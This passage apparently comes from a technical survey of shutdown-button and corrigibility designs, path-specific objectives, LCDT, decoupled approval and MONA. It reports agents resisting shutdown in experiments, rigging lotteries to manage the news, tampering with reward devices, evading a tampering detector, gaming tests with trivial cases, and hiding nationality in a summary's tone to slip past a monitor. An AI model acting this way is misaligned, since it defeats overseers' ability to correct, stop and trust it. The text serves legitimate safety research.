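The chance of a press no longer appears in the agent's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing from changing that chance in itself. Once somebody has pressed the button, the compensation is fixed and the agent can increase its utility only through U_S, so it shuts down. However, it does not prepare for shutdown beforehand. It builds machines that nobody can stop, because they produce 10 thousand paperclips and machines that stop on command produce 9 thousand.

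### The lottery ticket

An agent that maximises E(U_N | a, not B) acts as if nobody will press the button. Theorem 13 produced similar behaviour, but only for events whose probability the agent can't change. This agent can change the probability of a press and choose the circumstances in which it happens.

Benja Fallenstein described the consequence in 2014. Suppose a lottery ticket costs the factory 1 and wins one time in a million, and a win would raise output to 1,000. The agent can also build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

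| Plan | Chance of a press | E(U_N \| not B) | E(U_N \| do(not B)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Buy the ticket | 20% | 9.001 | 9.001 |
| Buy the ticket and build the device | Over 99.9999% | 1,000 | 9.001 |

With the device in place, the button stays up only if the ticket wins. The agent therefore values the plan at 1,000, so it buys the ticket, loses and shuts down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this an "infinite improbability drive" because the agent behaves as if it could make any unlikely event happen, as long as its button goes down whenever the event doesn't happen.

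The problem comes from conditioning on the button. The device adds an arrow from the lottery to the button, so learning that nobody pressed it raises the probability of a winning ticket from one in a million to 1. Conditioning on a sealed warning raised the probability of bad loans in the same way. If we instead intervene to keep the button unpressed, we cut that arrow and the ticket keeps its real odds, as the last column shows. Making the agent follow CDT doesn't help, because the conditioning is part of the utility function it maximises. The agent is managing the news, in Lewis's phrase, because it has arranged for an unpressed button to be good news about the ticket.

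Armstrong calls the method that conditions on the real button the evidential counterfactual, and the method that Taylor's die implements the causal counterfactual. After a reader's questions led him to correct an earlier classification, he concluded that the evidential version is both biased (his word for riggable) and influenceable, and that the causal version is neither. But with the causal version, people may resist an agent whose button has failed, so he kept looking for repairs.

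### A wire that sometimes fails

Armstrong's original proposal already partly protected against the lottery plan. The signal from the button travels along a wire that fails rarely and at random, and the agent switches to U_S only if the signal gets through. The compensation then equals what the agent would expect if somebody had pressed the button and the wire had failed.

If the agent has the ticket and the device, it nearly always loses the lottery, and the device presses the button. The wire fails independently of the lottery, so the agent's compensation after a press is based on a losing ticket. The plan is worth 9.001, which is less than ordinary work is worth.

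This works only if the agent can't tamper with the wire. If it can, it will make sure the button goes down and the wire fails only when the ticket wins, and it will again act as if a win were certain.

Even if the wire is secure, the agent acts as if the signal will fail after any press. Fallenstein imagined it pressing its own button and offering a businessperson a bet. The agent would hand over everything it owns if the signal got through and receive ten times as much if it failed. The businessperson accepts, and the agent almost certainly loses everything. The bet also gives the agent a reason to press the button, because it values its winnings only if a press has made the wire's failure relevant.

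### Stratified indifference

Armstrong wanted the agent to be indifferent between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another, without involving worlds where they try to choose and fail. He thought that the ordinary compensation fails because it is based only on the net change in the probability of each choice. The lottery device shifts people's choice one way if the ticket wins and the other way if it loses, and these shifts need separate corrections. Stratified indifference provides these corrections by sorting worlds by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default act, such as doing nothing.

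Call the default act ∅ and the two utility functions u and v. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the probability that people choose u, and the probability that they choose v, if the agent takes ∅.
2. For each choice, work out what it would imply, under ∅, about everything that the agent's act can't influence.
3. Keep those implications, replace ∅ with the act a, and let everything downstream of the act change accordingly.
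4. Score the worlds where people would have chosen u by u and the others by v, whatever people choose after a.

Written as a formula, the value of the act is

S(a) = P(u | ∅) × E_u(u | a) + P(v | ∅) × E_v(v | a),

where E_u and E_v are the expectations from the third step.

In Armstrong's example, people are equally likely to choose either function, and the agent holds a ticket that wins with probability 10%. If it wins, the agent can spend the prize on raising the chosen function to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the agent leaves people alone, u is worth 0.1 on average to those who choose it and v is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so

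S(∅) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

Now suppose that the agent makes people choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Whenever they choose u, it is worth 1, so a method that raises the value of v to match would give the plan a value of 1. Stratified indifference gives less. Where people would have chosen u anyway, the ticket still wins only 10% of the time, so u is worth 0.1. Where they would have chosen v, the agent now spends any prize on u, so v never rises above 0.5. Therefore

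S(a) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30,

and the agent does better to leave people alone.

The drawback, as with the policy counterfactual, is that a real press may not change the agent's behavior, because the agent cares about what people would have chosen after the default act. Armstrong also noted that the agent doesn't particularly want to preserve people's means of choosing. Its later self will pursue whichever function people actually picked, while its present self wants the one they would have picked, so it has a motive to take control of its later self.

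### Correcting the agent's estimate

Another of Armstrong's repairs applies to agents that learn from people which of several rewards is the right one. Such an agent assigns each reward a probability and updates it as it learns. Let p(h) be the probability it assigns, after history h, to the right reward being R₀ rather than R₁. Armstrong replaces p(h) with a corrected estimate, p′(h), and uses it as the weight on R₀ in the agent's objective.

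The two estimates start out equal. For each act a, the designer calculates how far the next estimate would drift on average,

b = p′(h) − E(p(next) | h, a),

and adds this to the result, so that p′(next) = p(next) + b. The average of p′(next) is then p′(h), whatever the agent does, which makes the corrected estimate unriggable. This is a modified prior in the sense that the agent starts with the same probabilities as before but updates them by a different rule.

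Suppose that the estimate is 50% and the agent flatters people, which will move it to 80% or 60% with equal probability. The average is 70%, so b is −20 percentage points and the corrected estimate becomes 60% or 40%. The agent still learns from what people say, but it can't expect flattery to raise the corrected estimate.

A large correction can push the result outside the range from 0% to 100%. In that case Armstrong uses the valid probabilities that are closest to the ones he wanted and still have the right average. His lottery shows how this works. The agent starts at 50% and arranges for R₀ to be the right reward only if a one-in-a-million ticket wins. After a win the formula would give 149.9999%, so the corrected figure is 100%. To keep the average at 50%, the figure after a loss must be

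(0.5 − 0.000001) / (1 − 0.000001) = 0.4999995.

The arrangement therefore moves almost no weight. Suppose that a win raises the value of R₀ from 10 to 1,000, while R₁ is always worth 10. Giving R₀ full weight instead of half weight after a win adds 0.000001 × 0.5 × 990, or about 0.0005, to the agent's expected reward. Under the original compensation, the same change added hundreds of units.

The gain isn't quite zero because the agent still influences which reward counts in which worlds, even though it can't change the average. The chess player who reversed its reward before the toss exploited the same influence. But this agent never acts as if something unlikely were certain, so its bets are accurate.

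People may find it frustrating that, after a losing ticket, they have settled on R₁ but the agent still gives almost half the weight to R₀. Armstrong replied that the agent usually earns more when people share its goals, which discourages it from creating such a mismatch. He added that if the agent later manipulated people into agreeing with it, this would on average only undo the earlier manipulation. The second reply is not very reassuring, because the agent would still have manipulated people twice.

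### Paying for what has actually happened

The lottery plan works because the compensation after a losing ticket depends on worlds with a winning one. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by calculating the compensation from the actual history. Their agent should pursue a reward R until a set time t and a reward R′ after that. Just after t, it receives a corrective reward

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h).

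Here h is everything the agent has done and observed by then, V*(R, h) is the most it could expect from R given that history, and V(R′, π_A, h) is what its own policy, π_A, can expect from R′. Before the switch, the agent therefore expects

V(R′, π_A, h) + C = V*(R, h).

Before the switch, the agent does best to plan for R as though the switch would never come. After the switch, the compensation C is fixed, so the agent maximises R′. These two claims are Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 17.

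If the ticket has lost, h includes the loss, and the agent's compensation is 9 rather than 1,000. The theorem covers a switch at a fixed time, but a switch that depends on a press is harder because V*(R, h) would then have to describe an agent that carries on after people have tried to stop it. If people would fight such an agent, Taylor's problem could return.

At the concert, the robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward once a person has passed the door. Giving everyone a wristband would earn it 0.995 per person at the bar, but the correction subtracts exactly that amount. This leaves only the fines, which are 1/200 per person for giving everyone a wristband and 1/300 for judging by appearance. The robot therefore judges by appearance at the door and later serves whoever has a wristband.

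The correction subtracts the reward that the agent's later policy is expected to earn, so before the switch the agent expects the same total however it will behave afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C, so it has no incentive to keep the correction. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) × V(R′, π_A, h), where ε is small, so that the agent still benefits slightly from the later reward.

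In the concert example, the stake ε has to be very small. Giving everyone a wristband is worth −1/200 + 0.995ε, and judging by appearance is worth −1/300 + 0.5ε. If ε exceeds about 0.0034, the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband, so even a stake of 1% is too large.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Instead of using compensation, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preferences between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. He calls this property Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The agent may still prefer more paperclips to fewer among trajectories of the same length.

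Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, adding the chips would make them prefer the mint, so no single scale of utility can represent their choices. In a POST agent, no bonus can create a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley thereby avoids his own theorems about the stop button, which assume complete preferences.

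Outside training, an agent usually chooses between acts that make early or late shutdown more or less likely, rather than between definite lengths, and a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does. Thornley argues that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who likes all the flavours equally won't bribe the shop to rig a wheel that picks one. From these assumptions he derives a rule he calls Neutrality. If one act is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses it however likely each length is.

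In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it.

| Act | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent allows the shutdown, because allowing it is better by one paperclip in either column.

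Neutrality has nothing to say when one act is better given an early shutdown and the other given a late one. With further assumptions, including the usual axioms of expected utility for options of the same length, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. It ranks an act X by

N(X) = Σ u_l(X | l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u_l(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by P(l | X). Designers can still make some lengths count for more by adjusting the scale of u_l, but the weights are the same for every act. The agent therefore behaves as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment.

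Such an agent can still invest. If it can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 later, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. But it is reckless about anything that might get it shut down. Thornley imagines it can either earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work has an expected value of about $100 and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

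### The lottery under Neutrality+

Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length is, but it still uses the expected utility of an act given each length. The agent can influence the length, so the lottery objection applies.

Suppose the factory makes 5 if the agent shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late. Ordinary work then scores 15. If the agent buys the ticket and builds the device, it shuts down early with an output of 4 if the ticket loses, and late with an output of 1,000 if the ticket wins. This plan scores 1,004, so the agent will choose it and will almost certainly switch itself off early. Plain Neutrality permits this choice but doesn't require it, since the plan is worse given an early shutdown.

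Thornley concedes that his agents can manage the news, and he gives a case in which this leads one to resist shutdown. A coin will decide the agent's prospects. On one side, it earns $2 and shuts down late. On the other, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early with $2 and a 20% chance of lasting until late with $5. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will protect it if the second side comes up, which would reverse those two chances. Its expected earnings given a late shutdown are then

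without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.50

with the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33.

An early shutdown is worth 2 in both cases, so the robot raises the score from 4.5 to 5.33 and the agent builds it.

Thornley replies that the agent has to commit itself before the toss, because once it knows the result, resisting uses resources and changes only the probabilities of the lengths. Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, the score for building it falls to 3.33, so the agent doesn't build it. When a commitment is worth the resources, he argues, the agent will make it in the way that uses the fewest, which will usually be too obvious for people to miss. He adds that the best commitment will often be to shut down at once on hearing anything but the very best news, which he considers fairly benign.

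Costs are a good defence in the coin case, where any cost above about $0.42 is enough. They do little in the lottery case, where the device would have to cost nearly 500 before the agent did better by doing ordinary work. The point about benign commitments fits the lottery better, but the agent will still be useless to an employer who wants paperclips, because it will gamble and switch itself off instead of making them.

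A more worrying case arises when the agent could learn about its own power by surviving. If it resists and is still running later, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, allowing the shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and the agent resists. Thornley expects it to resist only feebly, because surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power. In his example, such an effort raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects this motive to weaken as the agent learns how powerful it is. He supports both predictions about future agents with arguments rather than experiments.

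### Training agents to choose lengths at random

The training method for POST is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes this reward as penalising an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent cannot remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best to vary them at random while pursuing its goal as well as it can at each length.

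Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares. The agents could collect coins and could press a button that lengthened the episode. They learned to do well at each length and to choose randomly between lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the two measures that the follow-up experiments use:

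neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins given l) / (most coins anyone could expect given l).

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The 2026 experiments used larger neural networks and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Networks trained with DReST scored 11% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones with the PPO learning algorithm, and 18% higher with A2C. The language models scored close to the maximum. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports results for a setting unlike those in training, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

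| Measure | Qwen without DReST | Qwen with DReST | Llama without DReST | Llama with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A perfectly neutral agent would never pay, so the result in the first row is still far from the target. How much this matters depends on how people use the models. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never pay to influence shutdown, but one that samples its answers, as language models often do, would pay in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Paying to influence shutdown directly is also simpler than building a device that makes shutdown depend on a lottery.

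Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on the measure of usefulness and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose that a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one 100. A conventional agent always presses the button that lengthens the episode and collects 100 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects every coin available at the length it chose. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off having kept his money. The dodger forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Jeffrey made the same objection to the sure-thing principle.

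Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley's theory suggests that random choices like these will be rare outside training, because every act there leaves every length possible and Neutrality+ therefore gives a definite ranking. But that ranking still does not count a longer working life as a benefit, and as a result the agent that stole $2 gave up about $97 in expected earnings.

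Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance is weak, and discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining either how to shut down or why. Thornley, however, offers POST as a third line of defence, for agents that have neither learned to do what people want nor acquired a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. We can learn little about such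 agents from models that comply once they understand an instruction.

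## Leaving one causal path out of the objective

The stop-button designs change what an agent earns when an event happens. Another group of designs keeps every event in the model but changes how the agent, or its training, adds up the consequences of an act. Each consequence affects the reward along a path of arrows in the causal graph, and the designer leaves one path out of the sum. For the forecaster, the omitted path would go from the published figure through panic to the run.

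Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say which of its states are good, and easy for an agent with a motive to push it into bad ones. People's tastes are an example. A video service may not know which tastes its users should have, but it may still not want its recommendation system to reshape them for profit.

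Let a be the agent's act, ā a baseline act that the designer picks, and Z(a) the value that the delicate variable takes after a. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective is instead

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ].

This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical is inside another. It gives the reward for doing a if the delicate variable had the value it would have had after ā. The rest of the calculation uses the real effects of a.

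If the delicate variable is panic and the baseline is to publish nothing, the forecaster reports 20%, as it does under the erasure rule, but nobody has to erase any forecasts. The drawback is that the employer needs a causal model to work out what would happen if nobody read the forecast, whereas erasures let the employer observe it.

### A recommender and its users' tastes

Suppose a video service must choose between a mixed feed and a sensational one for the coming month. A user's clicks on the mixed feed don't depend on the user's tastes. The sensational feed gets 3 more clicks than the mixed one from a user with narrow tastes and 2 fewer from a user with broad tastes. The feed can also change those tastes within the first few days. (These numbers are invented too.)

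| Users | Share | Clicks on the mixed feed | Tastes under the mixed feed | Tastes under the sensational feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 20% | 4 | Narrow | Narrow |
| Suggestible | 40% | 4 | Broad | Narrow |
| Steady | 40% | 10 | Broad | Broad |

The mixed feed averages 6.4 clicks per user. The sensational feed gets 7 clicks from each fan, 7 from each suggestible user and 8 from each steady user, an average of 7.4. An ordinary recommender therefore chooses the sensational feed, but only because that feed narrows the suggestible users' tastes.

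| Calculation | Mixed feed | Sensational feed |
|---|---|---|
| Let tastes change with the feed | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Condition on observing broad tastes | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Intervene to make all tastes broad | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Intervene to make all tastes narrow | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Hold each user's tastes at the mixed-feed baseline | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Conditioning on broad tastes compares different groups of users under the two feeds. Under the mixed feed, both the suggestible and the steady users have broad tastes, and together they average 7 clicks. Under the sensational feed, only the steady users still have broad tastes, and they click a lot whatever they are shown. This difference in users makes the sensational feed appear to cause more clicks, just as the device that pressed the button after a losing ticket made an unpressed button look like good news.

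Intervening on tastes avoids that mistake, but it gives everyone the same tastes, so the ranking depends on which tastes the designer chose. Neither choice describes the real audience, a fifth of whom had narrow tastes all along.

The path-specific calculation lets each user keep the tastes they would have had under the mixed feed. The sensational feed then gets 7 clicks from fans, 2 from suggestible users and 8 from steady ones:

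0.2 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.4.

The recommender chooses the mixed feed. If it could recognise the three groups and choose a feed for each, it would give fans the sensational feed and everyone else the mixed one, for an average of 7.0 clicks. A recommender allowed to gain clicks by changing users' tastes would average 8.2. The service therefore gives up an average of 1.2 clicks by not narrowing the suggestible users' tastes.

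The result also depends on the baseline. If the service took the sensational feed as its baseline, perhaps because it already used that feed, the suggestible users would count as having narrow tastes. The sensational feed would then score highest, at 7.4. So the designer has to decide which influence on users' tastes counts as normal, even without being able to say which tastes are good.

### Choosing and updating the baseline

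Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose a value for the delicate variable. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable usually develops, or hold it at its present value. The chosen value must not depend, even indirectly, on the act being evaluated, since that would restore the deleted path.

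The baseline can restart from the current state at each decision, so that the agent responds to changes that have already happened. An agent with the policy counterfactual, by contrast, could disregard a real press of the stop button. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 when clear and the long way is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

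Farquhar and colleagues also made this agent act at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent got −1.

### What the causal model must get right

No experiment can show the service how a suggestible user with broad tastes would react to the sensational feed, because that feed narrows the user's tastes. A randomised trial would show only that, under the sensational feed, users with narrow tastes average 7 clicks and users with broad tastes average 8. Suppose the designer assumes that the 80% of users with broad tastes at baseline would also click 8 times. The estimate for the sensational feed is then

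0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.8,

and the recommender chooses it over the mixed feed. The designer's graph contains no path from the feed through tastes to clicks, yet the recommender picks the feed that narrows tastes. The error comes from leaving out a common cause, since the users whose tastes resist change are also the ones who click most.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify the path-specific objective when effects last more than one step. Designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but can only argue for in the real world.

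The graph must also include every route into the delicate variable. If the feed changes which friends a user talks to, and those friends change the user's tastes, deleting only the direct arrow from feed to tastes still lets the recommender gain from changing tastes through friends. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the delicate variable from the rest of the world as well as from the act in their general graph. Designers must also be able to measure the variable, which is hard for beliefs and tastes, and make the ethical decision of which variables to protect. In their simulation of a recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but let the system build up users' loyalty.

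### Harm as a side effect

An agent that gives a variable no weight has no reason to damage it, but no reason to protect it either. Suppose the video service adds a third feed, which gets 0.1 more clicks than the mixed feed from every user at baseline tastes but leaves everyone with narrow tastes. It scores 6.5, so the path-specific recommender chooses it over the mixed feed. Next month, the baseline starts from the new tastes. If those tastes persist, the sensational feed now scores 9.4 and the mixed feed 6.4. The recommender chose the third feed for the extra 0.1 clicks per user, not for its effect on tastes, but it still gets more clicks later because of that effect.

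Freezing the baseline at the users' original tastes would remove the second month's gain. It would not prevent the first month's damage, and the recommender would keep serving people based on tastes they no longer had.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method is meant for stable variables, meaning ones that an agent is unlikely to harm without trying. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. If one feed in a thousand would ruin people's tastes, a recommender that is rewarded for ruining them will search for that feed, while an indifferent one will rarely come across it.

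This defence works only if the harm is unrelated to what remains in the objective. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of users who are most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender that only tries to match their present interests will radicalise them about as reliably as one that aims to. Removing the incentive protects against a search for harmful recommendations, but the recommender still finds them when it searches for interesting videos.

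Their simulation has ten types of users and ten types of articles, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Neural networks recommend the articles, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that make users predictable. When the researchers calculated the scores as if users' tastes had stayed at a baseline, actual tastes drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell. All three ways of choosing the baseline had similar effects, and none stopped the drift. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

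A designer could add a penalty for any change in tastes. The recommender would then have an incentive to stop users' tastes from changing for other reasons, such as reading a book, so it would again have an incentive to control their tastes. Penalizing only bad changes would avoid this, but it requires the list of good and bad tastes that the designer couldn't write. Without that list, the designer needs evidence that the ordinary side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues think harmlessness is hard to prove, although one example of harm is enough to disprove it.

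### Assuming no influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online post, builds a similar deletion into the decision theory itself. Under LCDT, short for "lonely causal decision theory", the agent uses a causal graph as in CDT, but before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to anyone else's decision or to its own later decisions. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now. This is meant to rule out deception, because an agent that believes it can't affect what people decide has no reason to mislead them.

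One of the post's test problems concerns a system that can't tell whether it is being tested or is already in use. Misbehaving in a test earns 1 and ends the episode, because an overseer catches it. Misbehaving in use earns 4. Behaving well earns nothing and leads to the next stage. With one test followed by one real use, a system that misbehaves with probability p at each stage expects

p + 4p(1 − p),

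which is highest when p = 5/8. The best policy therefore behaves well 3/8 of the time, in the hope of getting past the test. An LCDT agent assumes that the overseer's reaction doesn't depend on its behaviour, so it sees no benefit in waiting. It misbehaves at once and the overseer catches it, which is what its designers want.

The agent still needs some probabilities for the decisions it has cut off. LCDT gets these from the agent's prior expectations about its own act. The post admits that it isn't clear how to calculate that prior, but notes that it makes no difference in the test problems. It would make a difference at the bank, where the depositors' decisions determine whether a run happens. If the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of publishing a warning, it puts the chance of a run at

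0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 56%

whatever it publishes. It therefore publishes 56%, which is high enough to start a panic. A forecaster that was sure it would publish 20% would do so, and one that was sure it would publish 92% would do that. These are the same two fixed points that a network can reach when its training takes the outcome as given. The path-specific objective avoids the ambiguity because the designer chooses the baseline, while an LCDT agent takes it from its own habits.

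The post concedes that an LCDT agent couldn't ask a person to open a door, since it would expect the request to have no effect. If a person has to approve its answers, it has no preference among them. For the same reason, it has no reason to leave itself a note. The post therefore proposes using such agents for simulation, where the task is to predict what a person or group would do. An LCDT agent can keep an accurate model of how people react to it, because it cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision.

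A more serious difficulty is that someone or something must label the agents in the graph. If the model represents the depositors as a curve relating published figures to withdrawals, it contains no decisions to cut, so the forecaster behaves like an ordinary causal agent and publishes 92%. The post's hope is that a good model of the world will mark agents by default, or that the system can learn to do so from people, who tend to see agents even where there are none. Side effects are also possible. An LCDT agent that gained slightly from a misleading sentence would have no reason to leave it out, because it doesn't believe anyone will act on the sentence.

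### Judging an action other than the one taken

A delicate variable can also be the device that delivers the reward. Suppose an overseer scores an agent's actions, but the agent can tamper with the device that records the scores. If the agent tampers and receives a high score for it, training makes tampering more likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection by drawing two actions:

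1. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy.
2. It performs the first and submits the second to the overseer as a question.
3. The overseer scores the second action for its long-term merits, and the device records the score, which the first action may have distorted.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, according to the recorded score.

Suppose the overseer gives a score of 1 for doing the task and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the next score the device records. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

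| Action judged | Average score if the agent has just performed it | Average score if the agent draws it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, both actions benefit equally from the tampering, which adds 5 to each on average, so doing the task keeps its true advantage of 1. The general proof is just as short. Write k for the action judged, δ(k) for its true score, c for the distortion and g(k) for the direction in which training would adjust the policy to make k more likely. The average adjustment is

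E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The second term splits into two factors because the action performed, which determines c, is independent of k. One factor, E[g(k)], is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, which leaves only the true scores. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat the method as a special case of their own method, with the agent's current policy as the baseline.

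Uesato and colleagues tested the method with two learning algorithms in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represents the score, so an agent can corrupt its feedback by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
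| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent with a reward it couldn't corrupt still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the rate in the last row is about what to expect from accidents. Much of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval alone. Agents trained on it didn't seek out chances to tamper, although they took the ones they met. Penalising detected tampering worked badly. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. Each figure averages only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test whether people could give equally good judgements.

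The proof also requires tampering to distort every score equally. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to the scores for tampering, as it might if the agent persuaded its overseer that tampering was good. If the agent tampers with probability q, the average score for tampering is 10q, which exceeds the true score of 1 for the task when q is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues call such acts self-aggrandising. They suspect that the method can still work while these acts are rare, which is consistent with this example, but they leave a proof to future work.

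### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, delete the path from an agent's present action through its later actions to later rewards. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase

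the reward now + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement:

the reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. An agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. If an early step would help only by setting up a trick that the overseer hasn't foreseen, training doesn't reward that step.

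The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and gave both methods the same feedback.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on independent tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, which makes the setting rather artificial.

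The second environment was a loan office. The model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

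0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly this ceiling, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

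The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but agents trained one step at a time didn't. Training with MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that started out always blocking the camera.

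The overseer must rely on prediction to anticipate consequences. In the loan office, the team also tried basing approval for a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden signals came back because the copy also responded to tone. Accurate predictions can reward hidden signals too. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, expect an accurate decision and so value the summary highly, without anyone telling the overseer why.

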